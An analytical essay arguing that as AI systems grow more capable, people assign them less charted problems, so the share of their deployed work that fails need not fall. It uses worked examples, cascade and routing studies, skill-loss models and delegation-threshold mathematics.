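# Why more capable AI may be assigned ever less charted problems

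## The argument, and what makes a problem charted

A fire captain at a burning house has usually commanded at many other house fires. The captain knows how flames tend to spread through a house and which signs come before a collapse, because earlier fires soon showed whether the captain had read the signs correctly. The same captain has no such experience to draw on at a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding on the structural supports has taken unexpected damage. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, use the skyscraper as an example of a situation whose rules even a veteran has had no opportunity to learn.

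People give artificial intelligence (AI) systems both kinds of problem. A system that sorts insurance claims is usually in the position of the captain at the house fire. A system that a government consults about an unprecedented policy is closer to the skyscraper case. Developers mostly report progress on tests whose questions have known answers, and newer systems tend to make fewer mistakes on these tests than older ones. There is an argument that this improvement need not reduce the share of AI's work that goes wrong, because the work changes along with the systems. The argument covers systems that pursue the task people set them and get it wrong, not systems that deceive or sabotage.

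### The four steps

Call a problem charted, for the moment, if people have solved others like it and know how their solutions turned out. The argument then runs:

1. People hand more tasks to a more capable system.
2. The tasks they newly hand over are, on the whole, less charted than the ones they handed over before.
3. At any given level of ability, a system fails more often at less charted tasks.
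4. So the share of failures in the work that systems actually do need not fall as systems improve.

The conclusion is only that the error rate in assigned work need not fall, which is a weaker claim than that it will rise. The rate could fall more slowly than the tests suggest, stay flat or rise, depending on how fast the assigned work shifts compared with how fast ability grows. The premises do not specify either speed. The conclusion means only that we cannot infer that half as much of a new system's work will go wrong because it makes half as many mistakes on a test. A falling error rate at one company therefore would not refute the conclusion, nor would a rising one show that rates rise in general.

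For the first premise, *the last era of human mistakes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a thought experiment. Suppose someone had to choose the moves in a chess game with thousands of lives at stake. Not consulting a chess computer would be deeply irresponsible. The essay extends this to nearly all important decisions once AI is good enough, partly because people who declined its advice would lose power over time to people who took it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a more ordinary mechanism. A person who delegates a task gets less practice at it; where the skill decays without use, doing the task alone becomes costlier or less effective, and the next delegation looks more attractive. (This second mechanism would increase delegation even if the AI never improved.)

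The LessWrong essay also supports part of the second premise. It predicts that AI will outperform people first in areas with good feedback loops, and that good advice on wildly unprecedented situations will be among the hardest things to automate. If so, the tasks people have not yet handed over are, at any moment, less charted on average than the tasks they have. But the essay gives only the order in which tasks would go to AI, and doesn't guarantee that people will eventually hand over the rest. In the period it describes, AI is still worse than the best humans in unprecedented situations, and because feedback is missing, nobody can easily tell how good its advice is. People therefore fall back on the trust or distrust they started with, and some of them might keep such problems for themselves.

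### Three error rates

The simplest picture of progress holds the tasks still. A post of January 2018 on the blog Freedom to Tinker considers systems for jobs such as facial recognition and measures them by the percentage of examples from a population that they get wrong. In its model the human error rate is constant and the system's error rate falls exponentially, crossing the human one at a time *t\**. If a right answer is worth *R* and a wrong one *W*, a decision made with error rate *e* is worth on average

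*R* − *e*(*R* − *W*).

Before *t\** people do better without the system, so AI adds nothing. Just after *t\** the value climbs steeply, and then it levels off towards *R*. The population of cases never changes in this model. The post says that people may use more of a service once it is better, and that a better solution to one task may make other tasks easier. It treats both as reasons to expect somewhat more benefit than the model predicts. Both can also change the mix of tasks, and their effect on the error rate is separate from their effect on the benefit.

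Three error rates matter here. Let *f*(*x*) be a system's chance of failing at task *x*. The *fixed-task error rate* is the average of *f* over a set of tasks that stays the same from one system to the next. Capability is how likely a system is to succeed on such a set. The *deployed error rate* is the average of *f* over the tasks that people actually give the system. The *marginal error rate* is the largest value of *f* among those assigned tasks, or the chance of failure on the riskiest task that people are still willing to hand over. The set of assigned tasks depends on *f*, since people decide what to hand over partly by how well they expect the system to do.

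A hypothetical insurer receives 100 standard claims, 100 unusual claims and 100 claims without precedent. It lets a system decide a kind of claim only if the system gets at least 90% of that kind right. This minimum is the insurer's delegation threshold.

| | Older system | Newer system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures on standard claims | 4% | 1% |
| Failures on unusual claims | 20% | 8% |
| Failures on claims without precedent | 50% | 25% |
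| Fixed-task error rate, all 300 claims | 24.7% | 11.3% |
| Claims that the insurer hands over | standard | standard and unusual |
| Deployed error rate | 4% | 4.5% |
| Marginal error rate | 4% | 8% |

The newer system is better at every kind of claim, and its fixed-task error rate is less than half the older one's. Its deployed error rate is still slightly higher, because it now also decides 100 unusual claims and gets 8 of them wrong, compared with 1 of the standard claims. If it decided only 75 unusual claims, its deployed rate would be exactly 4%, the same as the older system's, and with fewer it would be lower.

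The insurer may still be better off. If its own staff used to get 15 of the 100 unusual claims wrong, the old arrangement produced 19 failures across standard and unusual claims, and the new one produces 9. Judging whether handing over the work was a mistake requires comparing the deployed error rate with the human baseline, which is how often people would succeed at the same tasks without the system.

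*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports measured error rates of the deployed kind. For organisations that want to automate particularly challenging tasks, it compares policies that release an AI's answer only if the answer reaches a certain score. The error rates cover only released answers. With thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, policies that stop after the first round have error rates above 10%. A policy that requires a perfect score and allows ten rounds has an error rate of 1.48%. The policies differ in the number of rounds as well as the threshold, so the stricter threshold may not account for the whole gap. Each figure describes an AI combined with a rule about which of its answers count as finished work, not the AI alone.

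### The three conditions

A problem is fully charted if people or machines have solved similar cases, results come back soon enough and clearly enough to correct the method, and the conditions behind the earlier cases still hold. A problem that lacks any of these is uncharted, though the degree varies. For example, a claims handler may have seen two similar cases or two thousand, and may learn the outcome in an hour or in ten years.

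The conditions come from research on when to trust human judgement. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for spotting typhoid fever early. He thought the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction. He was always right, because his hands carried the infection from patient to patient. Hogarth had earlier coined the term *wicked* learning environment for settings like this, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes to the judgements that produced them.

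The 2015 paper adds a comparison between the setting in which a person learns something and the setting in which the person applies it. Its running example is a personnel manager who selects applicants with a test. If she has never hired anyone who scored below 10, she has no records of how such people perform. If the people she hires also get excellent mentors, their good work seems to confirm the test even though the mentors deserve some of the credit. If the local university lowers its admission standards and the best candidates stop applying without her noticing, her records are accurate but describe an earlier pool of applicants. These mismatches are systematic, so observing more cases may not help, as Hogarth and colleagues point out.

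Kahneman and Klein reached a similar view, though Klein had studied fire commanders and admired expert intuition, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. They agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment with stable regularities, prolonged practice, and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". They cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they are expert at some tasks and not at others. An auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable and much less so on signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. So whether a problem is charted depends on the particular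 task, and the profession or field is a poor guide. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* reports a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

The conditions so far concern people, and mostly their intuitions. Kahneman and Klein also list conditions for building an algorithm that replaces human judgement, which is part of the reason to expect similar limits on AI systems, even though these learn from far more material than a person can read and can work through a problem step by step. Three of the conditions are a body of similar cases, a reliable and measurable criterion of success, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. The other two are confidence in the choice of variables and a benefit that justifies the cost. Kahneman and Klein had in mind statistical formulas like those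 used to decide on personal loans. A present-day language model does not need a body of past cases from one field, and it can connect a problem to something similar in a distant one, so the first condition is easier to meet than it was in 2009. It is harder to see how broad training would reduce the need for a reliable criterion of success or for stable conditions.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook because a problem can change while looking the same. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that a system may pursue the intended task and still fail to carry over what it learned. The inputs *x* can have the same distribution as before while the relationship between *x* and the right answer *y* has shifted. For example, when a town's main employer is about to close, loan applications from the town can look the same as last year's, but the same income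 now predicts a different likelihood of repayment. Sienicki and Sienicki add that changed conditions do not by themselves establish that a system will fail, since that depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to those changes.

The extreme case for the second condition is older than any of this work. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, described public policy problems, such as where to put a motorway, as "wicked", though they used the word in their own sense. Planners cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then undo it, so they get only one attempt, and its consequences last. There is also no final verdict on that attempt. Rittel and Webber argued that nobody in a plural society has an undisputed definition of the public good, and that policies responding to social problems cannot be "meaningfully correct or false". Planners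 therefore have no second try in which to use feedback, and people may never agree on what the feedback was.

### Difficulty, stakes and irreversibility

An uncharted problem is not the same as a hard one. Poker is hard, and a skilled player loses many hands, but Kahneman and Klein class it as a high-validity environment because the regularities of the game are stable and good play reliably improves a player's chances. Long-term political forecasts require no intricate reasoning, and anyone can produce one in a sentence. Yet the highly educated and experienced experts whose forecasts the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment and call the task "simply impossible".

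The third premise is therefore plausible only as a comparison between tasks of similar difficulty, or as a statement about averages. A system may well fail more often at a very hard chess problem than at a mildly unusual insurance claim, although the chess problem is more charted. If the newly assigned tasks were less charted but also much easier, the argument would no longer support its conclusion.

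A problem's stakes are also separate from how charted it is. In the LessWrong essay's chess game, thousands of people die if the player loses, but that doesn't make the position on the board any less familiar. Stakes determine how bad a failure is and may influence whom people ask for help, but they don't in themselves make failure more likely.

Irreversibility is close to the second condition, and Rittel and Webber's motorway shows why, but the two are not the same. A surgeon who removes an appendix cannot put it back, but surgeons have removed a great many and know how those patients fared. They have learned from those operations what they would have learned from a second attempt on the same patient. An irreversible act is uncharted only if there are no such earlier acts, or if they were too different to learn from.

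### Four test cases

A mathematician asks an AI system to prove a new theorem in a form that a computer can check. Nobody has proved it, and perhaps no known proof resembles the one it needs, so the first condition may fail completely. The other two hold about as well as they ever do, because a checking program can test each attempt and the rules of logic don't change. Kahneman and Klein mention a word puzzle with the same structure, in which people look for one word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone recognises it as right. The system can likewise discard its failed attempts and deliver only a proof that passes. The theorem is uncharted by the definition, but only in one respect, and it may be among the safer problems to hand over, so novelty alone is a poor measure of the risk.

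A hard chess position is charted, even though a player can lose from it. The exact arrangement of pieces may be new, but the patterns in it have occurred before. Researchers estimate that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns on sight, and Kahneman and Klein name chess as one of the few activities in which a master will not meet a genuinely new challenge. A program can also play the position out against itself as often as its operator likes and get a result each time.

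In the first weeks of an epidemic of an unknown disease, all three conditions are only weakly met. Few patients have gone through the whole illness, deaths trail infections by weeks, and past epidemics involved different pathogens and populations.

In the last case, a tenant who has never disputed a deposit asks a chatbot to draft the letter. The problem is new to the tenant, but the chatbot's training data probably contain many such letters, along with advice on which ones work. The problem is charted because the definition depends on what the problem-solver has had the chance to learn from. People who judge by their own experience will therefore mistake some charted problems for uncharted ones. They can also make the opposite mistake. If the legislature changed the rules on deposits last month, the letter still looks routine, but the third condition is no longer met.

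### Data that do not yet exist

Greater intelligence can help with uncharted problems. A better reasoner learns more from the same evidence and notices when a new problem resembles an old one, even if others missed it. It can also sometimes work out how conditions are changing. Hogarth and colleagues observe that a changing environment can still be kind if the learner can infer the pattern of change from past experience, as with the seasons.

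This has a limit. The personnel manager has no performance records for applicants who scored below 10, because she never hired any. A cleverer analyst could use theory or data from other firms to make a better guess about how they would have done, but no analysis of her files will produce records of events that never happened. Likewise, there can be no records of a new drug's side effects after ten years of use until someone has taken it for ten years.

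The LessWrong essay is consistent with this. It holds that sufficiently good AI systems could catch and prevent significant human errors in whichever domains people wanted, but that a world with such systems might still collapse under challenges that were just too difficult, though not through foolish errors. The deployed error rate counts a wrong answer as a failure whether it was careless or the best anyone could have given. Better reasoning removes careless failures, but failures that come from missing data remain until somebody collects the data, which can take time that no reasoner can skip. For example, the manager could hire a few low scorers and see how they do. A very capable adviser might suggest this years before she thought of it, and might pick the applicants from whom she would learn most, but they would both still have to wait for the same first year of work.

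## How the newest and hardest problems reach the most capable systems

Organisations sent their hardest cases to their most capable members long before they used AI. A call-centre agent who cannot explain a charge on a bill passes the customer to a supervisor, and a family doctor refers a puzzling rash to a dermatologist. If people treat AI systems the same way, the first two premises could come true without anyone planning it. But some ordinary ways of dividing up work don't support both premises, because they give a system much more work without making that work any less charted.

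### Referral upward

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, built an economic model of a firm in which matching problems with the people who know how to solve them is costly. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the exceptional or harder ones to specialists.

Suppose a factory has 100 machine operators, and each machine develops a certain fault once every four years. Training every operator to repair it would waste effort, because each would rarely use the skill. One mechanic who handled the fault for all of them would use the skill about 25 times a year.

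Escalated cases are therefore rarer than the cases that stay, which is roughly what the second premise requires. But the mechanic can learn plenty from 25 repairs a year, so the fault is well charted for the mechanic even though it is close to uncharted for each operator. An AI system that took exceptions from thousands of firms would be in the mechanic's position, as long as its developers found out which fixes had lasted.

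Garicano's model also assumes that somebody knows the answer. In practice, operators pass on whatever they cannot solve, without knowing whether anyone can. A problem that nobody has solved therefore travels to the top of the chain and stops there. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey later work that applied such models to wage inequality, firm growth and offshoring. They describe the empirical literature, which is about human organisations, as young but so far supportive.

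### Cheap models first

Developers have built something like Garicano's firm out of language models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In model routing, a separate program examines each query and picks one model to answer it. In cascading, a small, fast model answers first, and the query goes on to a larger model only if the first answer fails a quality check.

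The main motive is cost. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, found that fees for commercial models could differ by two orders of magnitude, and that a cascade could match the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that their cascade scores each answer with a small trained model and uses a threshold to accept or reject it. It also cites a more detailed case study from *FrugalGPT*, in which the cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy at a fifth of the cost.

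A hypothetical firm shows what a cascade does to error rates. It receives 1,000 queries a day, 900 routine and 100 unusual. Its strong model fails on 2% of the routine queries and 20% of the unusual ones. To save money, the firm puts a cheap model in front. The cheap model answers 800 routine queries, getting 16 wrong, and 20 unusual ones, getting 10 wrong, and passes the rest to the strong model. Later the firm buys a new strong model that fails half as often on both kinds.

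| | Old strong model alone | Cheap model, then old strong model | Cheap model, then new strong model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine queries the strong model receives | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Unusual queries the strong model receives | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Strong model's failures | 38 | 18 | 9 |
| Strong model's deployed error rate | 3.8% | 10% | 5% |
| Cheap model's failures | none | 26 | 26 |
| Failures among all 1,000 queries | 38 | 44 | 35 |

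The new strong model is twice as reliable as the old one on each kind of query, yet it gets 5% of its queries wrong, compared with 3.8% when the old one worked alone. This is a *selection effect*, a change in the deployed error rate caused by a change in which tasks people assign. The firm's customers are still slightly better off, with 35 wrong answers a day instead of 38. Routing makes the second premise true of the strong model but not of the two models together, which still answer the same 1,000 queries.

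The effect can also grow as the cheap model improves. If the cheap model became good enough to answer all 900 routine queries and still passed the same 80 unusual ones to the new strong model, the strong model's error rate would double to 10%, although neither model had become worse.

The example optimistically assumes that the strong model does as well on the queries it receives as on any others of their kind. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) points out that passing a query to a stronger model improves accuracy only if the first model is wrong and the stronger one is right. Some queries are difficult for both models, and the strong one may fail on those too.

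Measurements on real systems fit the first part of this picture. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran four sizes of the same family of models on 753 search and coding tasks, sorted by how long human experts needed to solve them. On tasks that took people up to six seconds, the smallest model's success rate was 87% of the largest one's in search and 92% in coding. On the longest tasks, which took people up to an hour, the figures were 25% and 17%. The case for paying for the large model is therefore strongest for long tasks. The large model also does worst on those tasks, since success fell with task length at every size.

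The same researchers then had the models bid for tasks by submitting short plans, and gave each task to the model with the best balance of predicted value and cost. This cut reliance on the largest model by 52%, and the group did slightly better than the largest model alone. As the record of past auctions grew, the smallest models won more often. If the tasks they gain are the easier ones, the largest model is left with fewer tasks, which are harder on average. Task length is only a stand-in for how uncharted a task is, because a task that takes an expert an hour may still be thoroughly charted.

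A cascade can pass a problem to a stronger model only if it detects that the problem is difficult. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how well the confidence of JEV, a model that judges which of two answers is better, would work as a signal for passing cases on. When JEV's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 difficult pairs, in which the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 7 of 136 pairs of similar style. On prose with no reference answer, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right judgements from wrong ones. Such prose lacks a clear criterion of success, so a cascade may be worst at passing on problems that are uncharted because they lack feedback, and some of them will stay with the weaker model.

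High stakes can remove the reason to sort queries by difficulty. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigns a dollar cost to each error and predicts that, above some cost, sending every query straight to the larger model is better than using a cascade. The larger model then also receives the routine work, so its queries are easier on average. That threshold may be very high, though. One cascade gave a better trade-off than its larger model alone in the vast majority of scenarios, including some in which an error cost up to $10,000.

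### Promotion on past success

In the popular form of the Peter principle, organisations promote people who do well until they reach a job they do badly. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, examined a more precise version, in which firms promote people for success in their current job and neglect other observable traits that better predict success as a manager. Their records of sales workers at 131 firms were consistent with this version, and they estimated that the costs were high. They could not tell whether the firms were choosing badly, because the hope of promotion might motivate sales staff enough to make up for some poor managers.

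An insurer that lets a system set claims policy because it sorted claims well would be doing the same thing. The system earned its record on charted work, and that record is weak evidence of how well it would do work of another kind. Sales firms might justify their promotions as an incentive to sell, but the insurer couldn't use that justification, since a model doesn't sort claims any better in the hope of promotion.

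Another difference is that a salesperson who becomes a manager stops selling, while an AI system can take on the new job and keep the old one. Its routine successes still count in the error rate measured in deployment, so failures at the new job raise that rate less. Benson and colleagues also found that firms gave less weight to sales when the manager's job carried more responsibility. If buyers of AI are similarly careful, they will give less weight to a good record on easy work when the new job matters more.

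### Rising ambition

Better tools can also lead people to attempt things they were not attempting before. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that people will use more capable systems more heavily, in settings with higher stakes and with more freedom to act. On its account, people hold back now mostly because current systems aren't good enough for such use to make sense. The essay is mainly about systems that work against their developers, but this prediction applies equally to systems that only make mistakes. It directly supports the first premise, but it supports the second only if the new settings are also less charted, which higher stakes alone don't ensure.

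Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, states a more general version as the law of stretched systems: "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", and people will use any improvement to reach a new intensity and tempo of activity. He credits earlier researchers, including Rasmussen and Hirschhorn, with noticing the pattern. His main illustration comes from a study of the Gulf War by Cordesman and Wagner. Designers had meant much of the new equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' tasks, but commanders used nearly every advance to ask operators to do more, faster and in more complex ways. Woods thinks the same description could have come from health care or air traffic management.

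He also criticises what he calls the Substitution Myth, the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the work. The Freedom to Tinker model is similarly simplified, since it holds the population of cases fixed.

The law is a generalisation from observational studies of people at work, and it includes no estimate of how far or how fast systems stretch. More and faster work also isn't necessarily less charted. A hospital that uses AI to read twice as many of the same kind of scan has stretched its system, but each scan is as familiar as before. Only the commanders' third demand, for more complex work, bears on the second premise.

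### Loss of human skill

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a mathematical model of the loop in which lost practice leads to more delegation. A person faces many comparable tasks and delegates a share *p* of them to an AI. The person's skill *θ* and the AI's skill *a* both run from 0 to 1. Over time, the two quantities change as follows:

d*θ*/d*t* = *θ*(1 − *θ*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]

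d*p*/d*t* = *κp*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, doing tasks builds the person's skill, and delegating them lets it decay at a strength set by Δ. In the second, (1 − *θ*)² and (1 − *a*)² are the average losses from the person's work and the AI's, respectively. Delegation grows at a speed set by *κ* whenever the person's loss is larger than the AI's.

If *p* never changed, skill would settle at a single level. When delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. The person either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or loses the skill and delegates everything. The outcome depends on which side of a threshold the person starts, so a small difference in early reliance can change it.

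For a person exactly as skilled as the AI, the line lies at

*p* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* + Δ*a*).

With Δ = 2 and both skills at 0.5, someone who starts by delegating more than a third of the tasks ends up delegating all of them. With both skills at 0.8, the threshold falls to a ninth. In this model, greater skill protects a person against full delegation, so the drop comes from the AI's improvement. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that a better AI never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to full delegation, and can enlarge it.

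This mechanism applies only to the first premise. The tasks in the model are all comparable, so the person hands over more of the same kind of work. The person also has to see how well the AI does before relying on it more, and there is little such information on uncharted problems. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show what kinds of outcome are possible, and did not calibrate it to human behaviour.

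*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* reports some direct evidence for the loss of skill. In a field experiment, students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it, but worse than a control group once they lost it. A tutoring interface built on the same model, with guidance informed by teachers, largely removed this penalty, so the loss depends on how people use the system.

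Lost skill also lowers the human baseline, which can hide a decline in performance with AI. In an example from the same work, a person's performance falls from 90 to 85 with AI and from 80 to 70 without it. The advantage of using AI grows from 10 points to 15, even though the assisted work has become worse. Anyone who used this comparison to decide whether to delegate would delegate more.

### What people brought to Claude in early 2026

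In the March *Learning curves* edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) examined which users bring which tasks to which Claude models. It sampled use from 5 to 12 February on the chat product Claude.ai and through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Opus was the most capable of the three model classes compared and cost the most per unit of text. Anthropic matched tasks to occupations and measured their value by the average hourly wage of the US workers who do them.

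For every additional $10 in a task's hourly wage, the share of conversations that used Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API. People send more valuable work to Opus, the stronger model, but the sorting is loose. Paying chat users used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and still used it for 45% of educational ones. Developers sort more sharply, perhaps because they have more reason to switch between models when a program sends the queries.

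More experienced users also wrote more advanced prompts, with the schooling needed to understand them rising by almost a year for each year since the user had signed up. People who had joined at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and their conversations succeeded about 5 points more often, as judged by Claude. The gap in success shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow task, and was about 4 points with further controls for model, type of use and country.

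The gap's fall from 5 points to 3 is a problem for the argument. If experienced users had been bringing tasks on which Claude fails more often, comparing similar tasks should have widened the gap. The result suggests that their tasks were, if anything, ones on which Claude tends to succeed. Work that requires more schooling or earns higher wages is not necessarily less charted. Corporate valuation, for example, is well paid, but there are a great many worked examples of it.

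Long-standing users were much less likely than newer ones to give Claude an instruction and leave it to finish, and more likely to work through several versions with it. A simple reading of the skill-loss model would suggest that people hand over whole tasks more often as they gain experience. Anthropic cautions that early adopters may always have been more technical, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and so dropped out of the comparison.

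The strongest evidence against the second premise comes from the chat product as a whole. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average value of a task on Claude.ai fell from $49.3 to $47.9 an hour. The schooling needed to understand the prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would have needed to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. Anthropic was releasing stronger models over this period, but new users were arriving with questions about sports results and the weather, and some coding was moving from chat to the API, where the average task value rose. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chat conversations. However, Anthropic judged that the tasks had become slightly harder for a person to do without AI.

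Wider adoption can thus lower the average even as hard requests increase. If a service goes from 100 hard requests among 1,000 to 200 among 3,000, hard requests double but their share falls from 10% to under 7%. A falling average on Claude.ai doesn't show that any particular user became less ambitious.

The report contains less evidence about whether the work was new. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples, but the classification uses a standard catalogue of occupational tasks, which would put an unprecedented case in the same category as a routine one. Automated sales outreach, such as drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of API use in three months. So did automated market monitoring and trading, which included proposals for specific investments. Trading is closer to what the second premise describes, since Shanteau's review found that stockbrokers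 were among the professionals who performed poorly despite their experience.

The first premise applies to most users who find more work worth handing over when a system improves, whether or not that work is unusual. The second applies to a much smaller group. It is most plausible for the strongest model behind a router or cascade, and for organisations that already give a system their routine work and are now deciding what to add. It fits the general public poorly because many first-time chatbot users ask easy questions. If a provider serves both groups, its strongest model could get harder work while the average request to its chat service gets easier.

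## When harder assignments cancel out gains in ability

As with the insurer's claims, a system can be better than its predecessor at every task and still have a higher deployed error rate. Suppose an older system fails at 5 of 100 routine tasks. Its successor fails at 1 of them, so people also give it 100 new tasks, and it fails at 12 of those. The successor's deployed error rate is 6.5%, compared with 5% for the older system.

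The new system avoids 4 failures on the routine tasks. But the 100 new tasks produce 12 failures, 7 more than the 5 expected at the old rate of 5%. Those 7 extra failures outweigh the 4 avoided, so the average failure rate rises.

We can't tell from a single example whether this would keep happening as systems improve. That depends on how many slightly harder tasks are available after each improvement, and on who does the easy ones.

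### A model of delegation

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate of how people really assign work. Each system has an ability *c*. Each task has a difficulty *d*, which covers everything that makes systems fail at it, including how uncharted it is. The system's chance of success is

1/(1 + e^(*d* − *c*)).

It succeeds half the time when the task's difficulty equals its ability, 73% of the time when the task is one unit easier, and 95% of the time when it is three units easier. People hand over a task if the chance of success is at least *p\**, the delegation threshold. They therefore hand over everything up to a difficulty of

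*D* = *c* − ln(*p\**/(1 − *p\**)).

With a threshold of 80%, this limit is always 1.39 below the system's ability. If ability rises by one unit, so does the limit. On the hardest task within it the system fails with probability 1 − *p\**, or 20%, however able it is. The marginal error rate is constant because people respond to each improvement by moving the limit. (This assumes that a slightly harder task is always waiting. If people ran out of harder tasks, the marginal rate would fall too.)

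The average is more complicated. Suppose first that the number of tasks grows as e^*d*, so that there are about 2.7 times as many tasks at each further unit of difficulty. Write *x* for e^(*d* − *c*). The chance of failure is then *x*/(1 + *x*), and the assigned tasks are spread evenly over the values of *x* from 0 to *X* = (1 − *p\**)/*p\**. Averaging over that range gives

average error = 1 − ln(1 + *X*)/*X*.

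The formula no longer includes ability. With a threshold of 80%, *X* is 0.25 and the average error is 10.7% for every system. A stricter threshold of 90% would hold it at 5.2%. The average would still be the same for every system if tasks multiplied at a different rate. It would be 7.3% if they multiplied half as fast, as e^(*d*/2), and 14.1% if they multiplied twice as fast.

Now suppose that tasks are spread evenly above an easiest one at *d* = 0. The average error becomes

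[ln(1 + *X*) − ln(1 + e^(−*c*))]/*D*.

As ability grows, the top of this fraction settles at about 0.223 while the bottom keeps growing, so the average failure rate falls roughly as 1/*c*. It is 10.8% at an ability of 3, 4.8% at 6 and 2.1% at 12. With 1,000 tasks per unit of difficulty, the system fails at 175 of about 1,600 tasks attempted at the first level, 221 of 4,600 at the second and 223 of 10,600 at the third. Nearly all the failures occur within a few units of the limit, and the growing number of easy tasks lowers the average.

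Easy tasks no longer dilute the strong system's average error if they go to another system, as they do in a cascade. Suppose a cheaper system, one unit less able, takes every task on which it succeeds at least 80% of the time. The strong system then gets only a band of tasks one unit wide, just below its limit, and its average error is 13.5% at any level of ability. If the gap is two units, the band is wider and the average error is 9.5%, once the cheaper system is able enough to take any tasks. The average error for the two systems together still falls as both improve.

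The average failure rate doesn't rise steadily in any of these cases. For that to happen, the model must include failures that ability cannot remove, such as those that occur because the necessary data don't exist yet. Let *u* be the chance of such a failure, so that the chance of success becomes (1 − *u*)/(1 + e^(*d* − *c*)). If *u* were 3% for every task, the average in the evenly spread case would fall towards 3% instead of zero. If *u* instead grows with difficulty, from 1% at *d* = 1 to 2% at *d* = 2 and so on, the average falls to about 5.5% at an ability of 9 and then rises. Ordinary mistakes disappear quickly at first. Later, few are left to remove, and each extension of the limit adds tasks with more unavoidable failures.

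| Average error with an 80% threshold | *c* = 3 | *c* = 6 | *c* = 12 | *c* = 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tasks grows as e^*d* | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Tasks spread evenly | 10.8% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Spread evenly, cheaper system takes the easy ones | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Spread evenly, with unavoidable failures | 11.0% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 9.7% |

In the last row, people stop raising the limit at a difficulty of 20, where unavoidable failures alone reach the 20% they are willing to accept, and the average failure rate settles at 10%. If the number of tasks also grew as e^*d*, most of them would lie close to that limit and the average would settle near 19%. The people in this model know the system's chance of success on every task and hand over only the tasks that meet their threshold.

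### Choosing the threshold

The 80% in these examples was arbitrary. A threshold can be derived from what success and failure are worth. Let success bring a gain *G* and failure a loss *L*, both compared with leaving the task undone. A system that succeeds with probability *p* is worth using if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ 0, which means *p* ≥ *L*/(*G* + *L*).

A threshold of 80% therefore suits a task where failure costs four times as much as success brings in, such as $40,000 against $10,000. If failure costs only $100, the threshold drops to 1%. The mathematician who wants a machine-checked proof is in this position, because a failed attempt only wastes some computing time, so a system that fails 95% of the time could still be well worth using.

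The calculation changes if leaving the task undone is impossible, as in an emergency. The alternative is then a person who succeeds with probability *h*, the human baseline. The system is the better choice if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ *hG* − (1 − *h*)*L*.

This simplifies to *p* ≥ *h*, because the gain and the loss cancel out, however large they are. If people manage a task 30% of the time and a system manages it 50% of the time, it is rational to delegate, and refusing because of the system's 50% error rate would mean 20 more failures in every 100 cases. Where people are free to leave the task undone, the system has to do at least as well as people, and its expected gain must also at least equal its expected loss. With a possible gain of $10,000 and a possible loss of $40,000, neither a 50% nor a 30% chance of success is good enough, so nobody should attempt the task.

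If using the system saves an amount *S* compared with paying a person, the threshold in the forced case falls to *h* − *S*/(*G* + *L*). A saving of $2,500 on the task above would justify a success rate 5 points below the human one, so an organisation could sensibly accept more failures from the system than from its staff.

Forced decisions also behave differently in the model. If people's ability lies on the same scale as the system's, the system overtakes them on every task at the same moment and takes over all the forced tasks. With none left to add, further progress only reduces the error rate. Real systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, so they would take over forced tasks more gradually, but they would still eventually run out of new ones to take over.

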